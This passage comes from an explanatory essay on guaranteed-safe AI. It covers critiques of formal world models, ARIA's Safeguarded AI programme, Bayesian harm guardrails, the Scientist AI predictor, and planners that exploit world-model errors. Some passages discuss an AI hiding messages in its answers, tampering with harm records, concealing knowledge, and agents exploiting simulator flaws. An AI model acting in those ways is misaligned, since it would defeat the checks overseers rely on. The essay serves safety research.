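The description is accurate, but it also fits the braking filter, which replaced a question about a neural network with one about brakes. That was worthwhile because engineers can test brakes more easily than they can understand a network. So the objection depends on whether the world model is easier to get right than the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could be simpler than an AI that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess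 well. The comparison is too favorable, though, because people invented the rules of chess and know all of them, while nobody has a complete list of the rules of the human immune system.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large to verify. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but replies that the guarantees don't concern the weights of large AI models. This reply holds for any design that checks an AI's outputs before they take effect, as the braking filter does.

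#### The Mars lander

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the guarantees will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified properties of its software, but their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

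The example shows why a proof about software shouldn't be mistaken for a proof about a mission, but it doesn't show that a proof can't include physics. Dickson writes that no such guarantee exists for any engineered system in the physical world. That will always be true of guarantees without assumptions, but the proofs for the braking car and for Kumar and colleagues' robot arm do include physics. They apply to the real machines if a short list of assumptions holds, and engineers can test most of those assumptions.

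#### Accurate without being exact

Ammann's main reply to Dickson is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For instance, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar case. A driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can be sure they aren't speeding if they keep the reading at least 5 below the limit.

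This is correct, and it answers the complaint that models are simplified. But as the delayed brakes showed, a sound model also has to be narrow enough that something can be proved from it. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that building such models is feasible "risible." That is too harsh for cars and robot arms, since engineers have built such models for them. But the pedestrian example shows how quickly a cautious model of people makes a system impractical.

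Ammann also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the paddle with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but Ammann notes that nobody has certified how far the springs can deviate from the real rubber. A robot can win most of its games even if its model fails in one rally out of ten, but that failure rate is too high for a safety guarantee.

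#### Initial conditions

Dickson argues that a proof would also need detailed data about the starting state, which nobody can collect for a human being. A multi-year Google project mapped about one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann replies that only a deterministic model needs complete data. This is true of the car, whose proof requires d ≥ v²/(2b) at the start but not the position of each atom. How rough the data can be depends on how fast errors grow. The lane controller halves an error at every step, so its starting state hardly matters. If every step can double an error, an uncertainty of 0.001 can exceed 1 after ten steps, and a sound model soon has to allow almost any outcome.

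Ammann accepts that the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic behavior doesn't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds finds it frustrating that advocates point to well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility but to the dangers of AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary, while acknowledging that these are often different advocates. This criticism is hard to answer, since many of the most capable AI systems talk to people and write software for any purpose. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do. Both points are reasonable, but they leave the general-purpose systems themselves without a guarantee.

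Ammann proposes a way to limit an AI that might hide messages or dangerous effects in its answers. If a task has 1,024 correct answers, the choice among them can carry ten bits of hidden information. If a proof shows only one answer is correct, the AI can either give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This cleverly avoids the need to model human psychology. But a commenter asked what share of economically valuable work has provably unique answers, and that share is probably small. Ammann would also accept a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry.

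#### Every strategy has assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models by arguing that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. So if nobody can build a world model good enough to guarantee some property, then presumably nobody can ensure that property by other means.

Every strategy has assumptions, but different strategies need different ones. Testers assume that later use will resemble the tests. A braking test on a wet road involves the real friction between tire and road, even if nobody knows how to model it. Testing can therefore provide evidence, though not a guarantee, where no adequate model exists.

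They also argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate world models were possible. But an AI could exploit a single weakness that it understands well, whereas a safety proof has to cover every weakness. Also, an accurate world model is of little use to auditors if it is inside a neural network.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Manheim's essay shows this advantage. The claim was precise enough for readers to name the missing conditions, which is much harder when an assumption is buried in training data. But the model contains only the assumptions that somebody thought of, and the meteors were missing until Manheim added them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest discounting a guarantee by the chance that the model is wrong,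 which requires an estimate of that chance. They also suggest monitoring the system for signs of an error. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but says that they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. If the guarantee is conditional, however, it makes sense to keep checking the condition.

### What "safe for humans" would require

DNA synthesis machines produce DNA to order, and many people fear that someone will use AI to design a dangerous virus and have a machine make it. Both sides of the debate use this example, but they often have different specifications in mind.

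Tegmark and Omohundro write that a biochemical design AI would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans." Hatfield-Dodds thinks such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that scientists don't even know what all human DNA does. Dickson estimates the difficulty from the state of cell simulation. In 2022, researchers simulated a minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as simple as the minimal cell, one year in the life of one body would take almost 10^18 such simulations, and they would still leave out how the cells affect each other.

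One example in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper is an AI that uses a model of how molecular structures relate to disease to verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a conservative limit. The paper also mentions a much narrower goal, machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A commenter on Dickson's essay cites this narrower goal to call the idea of simulating whole bodies a straw man, but the paper includes the broad goal too.

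Ammann replies that a full simulation is needed only for exact predictions, such as how often an infected person will cough. To show that a virus can't infect people, it is enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pair lets the virus in. The model then covers a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometers instead of a whole body. The test is an over-approximation because it rejects every virus that could enter a cell, even a harmless one, and it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

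The proof would still need a sound model of how proteins interact, and surface proteins differ from person to person. The property is also much narrower than safety, because a sequence might encode a toxin or a crop disease, and a virus that can't enter human cells today might be able to after a mutation. Ammann wants to combine the test with a store of antibodies and monitoring for new threats, and says the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities.

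In another comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro says that the 2023 paper assumed a list of permitted sequences, for example from a biosafety board, rather than proposing an automatic test of which sequences are safe. The proof would show that no AI can make the machine produce a sequence that isn't on the list. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "provably safe for humans", but it is far more achievable.

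| Specification | What the proof needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence is safe for humans | A model of its effects on every human body, in every use | Harm to animals, crops and ecosystems |
| The virus can't enter human cells | A sound model of the interactions between viral and human proteins | Toxins, mutations and indirect harm |
| The sequence is on the approved list | Verified software and secure hardware | Whether the list is right |

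With an approved list, the world model only has to describe a machine and a table of letters. Engineers could verify the comparison with methods that already work for ordinary software. They would also have to show that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Dickson doubts that anyone can do this without intensive and continuous inspections, while Ammann suggests cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware.

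The board now has to answer the biological question, as Hatfield-Dodds's objection predicts. This is still an improvement on a machine that makes whatever it is told to, because an AI could order only sequences that the board has approved. But the proof would be just as valid if the board approved a dangerous sequence by mistake. Research would also slow down. There are about 10^60 different sequences of only 100 letters, so almost every new design would need the board's approval first.

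### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme that grew out of these ideas. Dalrymple's original plan, from 2024, centered on a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only after a proof about its risks. The workflow had four parts:

1. AI systems of roughly human-level ability help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with the safety specification. People review every change, because the proofs treat this model as the truth.
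2. A training process turns a powerful AI model into a controller that is easier to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller's risk stays below a limit for every starting condition in a stated set.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, checks the result. Only then does the controller go into operation.

Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. The domain had to be "known in principle", meaning that scientists understand it and can measure it well enough, and "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in the starting conditions don't swamp the forecast. These criteria select domains where the assumptions about equations, sensing and smoothness are most likely to hold. That is sensible for a first demonstration, but success there would be little evidence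 that the approach works in less orderly domains.

Dalrymple also had a larger political aim, and argued that competing countries and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. For this to work, the systems would have to make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

In November 2025, the programme stopped selecting a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million to its software tools for writing models and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than expected. A dedicated team no longer seemed worthwhile because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

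ARIA later also canceled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems. These applications were meant to show a much safer way to provide powerful AI than general-purpose chat. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. First-phase projects continue. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

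Ammann, who has since taken over from Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) explains that the programme changed because AI is progressing quickly and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where ARIA funds eight projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Power grids, transport and medical devices remain goals for later.

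Neither reason concerns the objection that the problem has only moved. ARIA did not conclude that trustworthy models of power grids are impossible, but the change postpones the test of whether people can build them. In cybersecurity, much of what must be modelled is software and processors, which people designed and can describe exactly. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so it may produce little evidence about world models of physical or social systems.

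Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people will have to audit these carefully. The programme is therefore developing tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such a tool might reveal that a do-nothing baseline lets any grid controller pass, or that the model of the server room ignores fires, though reviewers would still have to find out how fast a fire can heat the room.

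## Learned and Bayesian world models

Reviewers can check a hand-written model of a server room line by line. Nobody could write such a model for a hospital or for the effects of a new drug, so a program would have to learn it from data. Several learned models may fit the same records equally well and still predict different results for an action that nobody has tried. The simplest approach, training one model and relying on it, doesn't reveal these differences.

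A Bayesian learner instead keeps many theories, each of which assigns probabilities to observations. Each theory also has a prior weight for its plausibility before any data arrive. After each observation, the learner multiplies every theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are called the posterior weights, or the posterior. (The Gaussian processes in the section on statistical bounds work this way, with functions as theories.) The learner can then check whether any reasonably probable theory predicts that an action will cause harm.

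### Three theories about a server room

Suppose an AI system controls the fans in a server room and proposes to switch them off for an hour. The room gets warm in some hours even with the fans on, and a learner has three theories about it:

| Theory | Share of warm hours | Fire risk with the fans off | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.1% | 49.5% |
| B | 60% | 0.1% | 49.5% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 1% |

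Theory C is true, and it is the only one of the three that includes a battery that often catches fire without cooling. The operators accept a fire risk of at most 1%. If the learner averages the three predictions by weight, it gets a risk of 0.6% and allows the action. A more cautious rule uses the highest risk predicted by any theory with a weight of at least, say, 0.04%. That risk is 50%, so the rule blocks the action.

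If the room then gets warm in 30 of the next 100 hours, C's weight rises to 25% and the average risk to 13%. After 90 warm hours out of 300, C's weight reaches 99%. So averaging also gives the right answer eventually, and the cautious rule matters most before then.

### Harm bounds for independent and dependent data

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", has worked on turning this idea into a guarantee. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies guardrails that reject a proposed action if a cautious estimate of its risk is too high. It proves that such an estimate can be an upper limit on the true risk, even though nobody knows which theory is true.

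They start with independent observations from a fixed distribution and a finite or countable list of distinct theories, one of which is true and has a positive prior weight. A theorem by Joseph Doob from 1949 then implies that the weight of the true theory approaches 1. For a proposed action, let w be a theory's weight and h the probability of harm it predicts. The guardrail picks the theory c with the highest product of w and h. Once the true theory t has the largest weight,

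w_t h_c ≥ w_c h_c ≥ w_t h_t.

The first step holds because no theory has more weight than t, and the second because no theory has a higher product than c. Dividing by w_t gives h_c ≥ h_t, so the risk predicted by c is at least the true risk. The bound holds once there are enough observations, but the theorem doesn't give the number required, so the operators can't tell whether they have reached it.

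An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it has learned affects what it does next. The true theory's weight then need not approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. Let W = 1/w_t, where w_t is the true theory's weight. Observing z multiplies W by m(z)/p(z), where p(z) is the true probability of z and m(z) is the weighted average of all the theories' probabilities for z. The expected value of this factor is the sum of p(z) × m(z)/p(z) over all observations that can occur. The p(z) cancel, leaving a sum of m(z) that is at most 1, so W is a supermartingale, like the certificates for random systems. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

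The guardrail therefore has to consider every theory with a weight of at least α, where α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk that any of these theories predicts is at least the true risk, for every action and at all times. In the server room, C has a prior weight of 1%, so a 95% guarantee requires α < 0.05%. The cutoff of 0.04% was low enough.

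### What a positive prior weight costs

To choose α, someone has to know a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight without knowing which theory is true. A common prior halves a theory's weight for each additional bit needed to write it down. A true theory that takes 1,000 bits would have a weight of about 10^(−301), and α would have to be smaller still. The guardrail would then have to consider an enormous number of theories, including some that fit all the data but predict disaster from a harmless action. The data can't rule out such a theory unless someone tries the action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior to the agent.

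A low cutoff helps if an agent might tamper with the records of harm. As long as the recording works, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both. If the theory of actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

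### Ten levers and an explosion

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible features, which are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. A lever's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each actual reward includes random noise. The 1,024 possible lists serve as the theories and start with equal weight. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game, so the levers with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 rounds, and the team ran 10,000 games for each setting.

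A guardrail that knew the true list almost eliminated explosions when the permitted risk per round was low. At a limit of 10% per round, explosions were common even with this guardrail. A 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of an explosion. With α close to zero, the cautious rule rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

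A 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so the less restrictive settings had no such guarantee. The test also favored averaging, because the prior matched the way the hidden lists were drawn. The true theory was always among the 1,024, so the results don't show what happens when it is missing.

### The Scientist AI predictor

In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the posterior, and it might understate risks in pursuit of goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a suitable training process makes this very unlikely. Their proposed system, called Scientist AI, has three parts:

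- **Data preparation.** A program records most texts as claims that someone made. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth accelerates upward, the data contain the fact that it wrote this, and the network estimates separately whether the claim is true. Only measurements, results of computations and proofs enter the data as facts.
- **Training.** The network, called the Predictor, learns to match the posterior for a fixed data set. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world.
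- **Guardrail.** Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the chance of a specified harm. If the increase reaches a threshold, it withholds the answer.

The main theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that adds more than a permitted amount of risk even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

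The proof groups randomly initialized Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. Averaging over the groups proves the theorem that a trained Predictor is dangerous with probability at most R times C. If R is 10^(−12) and C is 1,000, that probability is at most one in a billion, but if C is 10^12, the theorem gives no protection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only algebra once one assumes the limit C, and that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice.

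Their argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one misconception, such as believing that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors, so R might be far larger than in the example. Tests could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors, but couldn't confirm it.

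The argument for a small C is stronger. No training signal favors Predictors for the effects they have, so training could only make dangerous ones more common through accidental correlations. Readers who doubt this can rely instead on a simpler result that doesn't need C. If the Predictor approaches the posterior, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe, the system becomes safe in the limit.

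Both results hold only if that guardrail is safe over the whole period of use, and checking each answer separately doesn't establish that. If each of 1,000 answers raises the odds of a harm by 1%, the odds grow by a factor of about 21,000, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have to check or assume that such increases stay within the permitted total. They also assume that the prior and the data were not designed to steer the outcome, and that at least one theory in the prior is correct.

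The paper leaves out misuse, errors from too little data or computing power, attacks through manipulated queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. It also measures danger by the posterior's own predictions, so it doesn't establish whether those predictions account for the relevant hazards. It presents no trained system and states what the data preparation must achieve without giving a finished algorithm.

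Bengio and colleagues also answer several objections:

- **The Predictor might learn to influence the world to make its predictions come true.** They reply that outcomes after deployment never affect the current training run and can only become ordinary data for a later one. This is convincing if developers follow the rule strictly, which means they can't choose among versions according to what happened after release.
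- **A prediction can change what it predicts, as a price forecast does.** The Predictor treats the release of an answer as an action with effects. The surrounding program then looks for an answer that would still be correct after its release.
- **The network might know more than it reveals.** The design makes it express its reasoning in statements that people can inspect, and training penalizes inconsistencies among them. They admit that this solves only part of the problem, because some internal knowledge may have no verbal form.
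- **A system without goals might be unable to compete.** Separate, audited code can run searches and take actions, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. Whether the combination is safe is a question they leave for later.

### When every theory is wrong

Without theory C, theories A and B in the server room example each start with a weight of 50%. After 30 warm hours out of 100, the odds in favor of A are 2^70/3^30, or about 5.7 million to one. The learner is practically certain of A, which is false, because A's 20% rate of warm hours is nearer to the true 30% than B's 60%. Both theories put the fire risk at 0.1%, so averaging and the cautious rule both allow the action, although the true risk is 50%. Even a fire would not change the weights, because A and B gave it the same probability.

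A Predictor that matched this posterior exactly would count as safe under the 2026 theorem.

Statisticians measure how far a theory is from the truth by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-probability lost per observation by using the theory instead of the truth. Here it is 0.028 for A and 0.184 for B. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the theories with the smallest divergence. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that collecting more data generally doesn't remove the effect of a wrong model. The posterior's uncertainty ranges also lose their usual meaning, so a 95% range may contain even the best-fitting value much less than 95% of the time.

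Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior ends up confined to a certain set of theories but may never converge within that set. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues contains an example. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with positive weight put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%. The learner is 99% sure of the first theory whenever heads are ahead by 12, and 99% sure of the second whenever tails are ahead by 12. In an endless series of tosses, the learner switches between them infinitely often.

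Learning can go wrong even when one of the available models predicts as well as possible. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; revised version in *Bayesian Analysis*, 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen generated data for which the best prediction was always zero. About half the points were exactly zero and the others were noisy, but every model assumed equal noise everywhere. The simplest model predicted zero and had substantial prior weight. Yet as the data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models that predicted poorly. The problem disappeared when the noise was equal everywhere.

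Their remedy, SafeBayes, raises the probability of each observation to a power between 0 and 1 before updating the weights, so the learner reacts less strongly to data. It chooses the power from the data, and in one example a power of about 0.4 restored good predictions. In the server room, a lower power would make the learner less certain of A, but B also leaves out the battery.

### Theories that leave things open

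Bengio and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption that the prior contains a correct theory by allowing theories to be programs of any length, which can express every known scientific model. But a learner also has to be able to use the theory. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes why this is difficult when the world contains other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other uses a strategy from some class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may lie outside it. If Bob uses a strategy that does, Alice's assumption about him is false.

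Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, deals with this by allowing theories to be incomplete. A theory can specify a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. The world models of Dalrymple and colleagues use sets of distributions for the same reason. For the server room, a theory might specify only that between 10% and 70% of hours are warm, and place no limit on the fire risk when the fans are off. This theory is true even if nobody has thought of the battery. The learner assumes the worst permitted case, a risk of 100%, and leaves the fans on. The drawback is the same as with the widened models of machines, since the learner would leave the fans on even if there were no battery.

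Infra-Bayesianism also changes how a learner updates. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the learner records the value it would have obtained in them. As a result, a plan that was best in advance remains best later, which ordinary updating doesn't guarantee when decisions depend on the worst case.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies credal sets to repeated choices. In each round, the learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution that the true theory permits, and the learner sees the outcome. The learner aims to do as well as someone who knows the true theory but not the adversary's choices. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a case with linear constraints. Its total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. They also show that several small generalizations are NP-hard,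 so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. The guarantee still requires the learner's class of theories to include a correct one, but that theory may leave much of the world unspecified.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent of this kind and tests it on two levers that pay out 30% and 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, pulling the better lever occasionally loses 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worse case.

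| Worlds and agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky, infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky, Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky, Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky, infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky, Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best choice. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the damage from a badly wrong prior but gave up far more reward when the world was usually safe. Every agent's hypotheses included risky worlds, so the experiment tested wrong weights on hypotheses rather than a missing hypothesis. The infra-Bayesian agent also handles only small problems in which actions don't change the state of the world. Aryal and colleagues leave larger and multi-step problems to future work.

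### Three ways to miss a hazard

A learned world model can assign a low risk to a dangerous action for three reasons, each requiring a different remedy.

| Reason | In the server room | More data | More computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth is outside the prior | No theory includes the battery | Generally doesn't help | Helps only if it allows a wider range of theories |
| The posterior is only approximate | Theory C is in the prior, but the program doesn't find it | Doesn't fix the search | Helps |
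| There is too little data on a rare harm | Theory C has its correct weight, which is still only 1% | Helps if the data distinguish the theories | Doesn't help |

If the truth is outside the prior, incomplete theories can help, provided that what they do specify is right.

An approximate posterior is a particular problem for the cautious rule because the rule depends on theories with very little weight. If a program samples 1,000 theories in proportion to their posterior weights, it has a 61% chance of missing one with a weight of 0.05%, so it would have to search specifically for theories that predict harm. The 2026 theorem addresses part of this problem, errors that combine to cause a serious harm, but only if C × R is small.

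Rare harms are difficult even with a correct prior and an exact posterior. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one of 10,000 patients, and a rival theory holds that it never does. After 1,000 patients without a reaction, the data favor the false theory by a factor of only 1.1, so the posterior weights barely differ from the prior. Averaging can therefore greatly understate the risk, while the cautious rule still considers the true theory if α is small enough. A single fatal reaction would refute the rival theory. For a harm such as an engineered pandemic, nobody can wait for that observation, so the learner must rely on its prior and on smaller events with the same causes. The Scientist AI design assumes that every future event follows a causal mechanism that also operated in the past.

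## What follows when the world model is wrong

No world model of a hospital or a power grid will be right about everything, whether people write it or a program learns it. How much risk its errors add depends on how often they occur and on whether the AI system's search for good plans leads to them.

### One error in a thousand steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple estimate. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification for n steps in the model, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

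(1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%. A 99% guarantee over the same 1,000 steps requires ε ≈ 0.00001, or one error in 100,000 steps.

As with the per-step failure risks discussed earlier, the total depends on how the errors are spread over time, so ε must limit the chance of an error given that the model has been right so far. The estimate also counts every error as a violation, although many are harmless.

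Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a short time and verifying it again before it continues. With ε = 0.001, a period of ten steps is safe with probability 99%. But a hundred such periods add up to 1,000 steps, so the overall probability of safety improves only if the operators use what they learn between periods to correct the model.

### From prediction errors to risk

When a world model predicts probabilities, its error is usually a matter of degree. That error is usually measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the model's probability for any event and the true probability. If a model predicts only whether a pump will fail, and it gives a 2% chance when the true chance is 2.1%, the distance is 0.001.

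Suppose this distance is at most ε at every step. The predicted and the real distribution then overlap by at least 1 − ε, so one can imagine drawing both next states together in such a way that they are equal with probability at least 1 − ε. If they are equal, the policy chooses the same action in both worlds, and the argument repeats from the same state. After n steps, the two histories are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the verifier has shown that the risk in the model is at most p, the real risk is therefore at most

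p + 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with imperfect models. Older proofs add up the errors and get nε instead of 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that this sum can exceed 1, the largest possible probability. They instead use the overlap between the predicted and real distributions, and show with an example that their bound is the best possible. In a safety version of their example, the model predicts that a machine never fails, but the real machine fails with probability ε at each step. Over 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001, their proof lowers the bound on the added risk from 100% to 63%. With ε = 0.00001, both bounds are about 1%, so the better proof mostly helps when the guarantee is already too weak to use.

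Lobel and Parr require the limit ε to hold for all states and all policies. For a proof about a single policy, it is enough that ε holds in every state the policy can reach in the model, for the actions it takes there. This is because the real and modelled histories match up to their first difference, so that difference must arise in one of those states.

A low average error on test data does not show that the world model is accurate enough for the safety guarantee to hold, because every run of the policy may include one of the few situations that the model predicts badly.

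The total variation distance can also be at its maximum when the error is tiny. If a model predicts exactly 80 °C and the real temperature is 80.1 °C, the distance is 1. For quantities like temperature, it makes more sense to predict a range and count the model as wrong only when the real value is outside it.

### How search turns rare errors into likely ones

Suppose an AI system proposes plans and a verifier checks each one against the world model. One in 1,000 of the plans that pass is in fact harmful, because the model contains an error. If the operators pick a passing plan at random, the risk is 0.1%. But if the AI system generates 5,000 independent passing plans, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

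1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%.

If the harmful plans also score best on the system's objective, the system will choose one. The risk stays at 1% only if no more than about two in a million passing plans are harmful.

Considering more plans raises the risk of choosing a harmful one only if the model's errors make harmful plans look better than the others. If harmful plans look no better, the best-looking plan is harmful with probability 0.1%, however many plans the system considers. But the errors often do make harmful plans look better, because precautions cost money. If the model leaves out a hazard, a plan that skips the precautions against it looks just as safe and is cheaper.

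Consider an AI system that sets the load on an overhead power line. The wire must not get hotter than 90 °C, because hot wires stretch and sag toward the ground. On a day when the air is at 30 °C, a load of x times the rated load heats the wire to

30 + 50x² + w

degrees, where w is extra heat from sunshine and still air. The model assumes that w is at most 10, so the verifier passes every load up to 100%. In fact w sometimes reaches 20, and then any load above 89% is too much. If the operators picked a load between 0 and 100% at random on such a day, it would be too high about 11% of the time. An AI system that maximizes sales picks 100% and overheats the wire every time. It doesn't have to be hostile or know that the model is wrong.

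Operators can reduce the risk by limiting the search. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, a random choice from the best-looking tenth is harmful at most 1% of the time, even if all the harmful plans are in that tenth. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. That requirement doesn't cover separate goals, such as selling electricity, which a system can keep pursuing without limit.

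### The agent that extinguished fireballs

The best-known example of this problem comes from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to simulate a version of the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs at the player. The network learned from recordings of 10,000 rounds of random play. They then trained an agent entirely inside the simulation. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100.

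In early experiments, the agent found ways to move that kept the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. These tricks worked only in the simulation. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied a setting called temperature, which controls how random the simulation is.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
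|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

The agents with nearly perfect scores in the simulation did no better in the real game than random moves. At the setting in the first row, however, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the simulation lacked the hazard and the agent was not really exploiting it cleverly.

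More randomness made the tricks harder to find, but too much made the game too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best randomness setting, 1.15, only by testing the agents in the real game. Nobody can tune a world model this way if a real-world failure would be catastrophic.

### When more planning makes plans worse

World models have improved a great deal since 2018, but the problem persists. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planners on three published world models, which predict what a simulated robot or moving agent will see after a series of actions. One common planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 predicted to do best, samples new ones similar to these, and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues carried out its plan after every round to see whether it worked.

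In a task that involves moving through a door between two rooms, 56% of the plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. The planner had solved 122 problems at some point in the 30 rounds, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. In all 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one, so the errors made bad plans look better.

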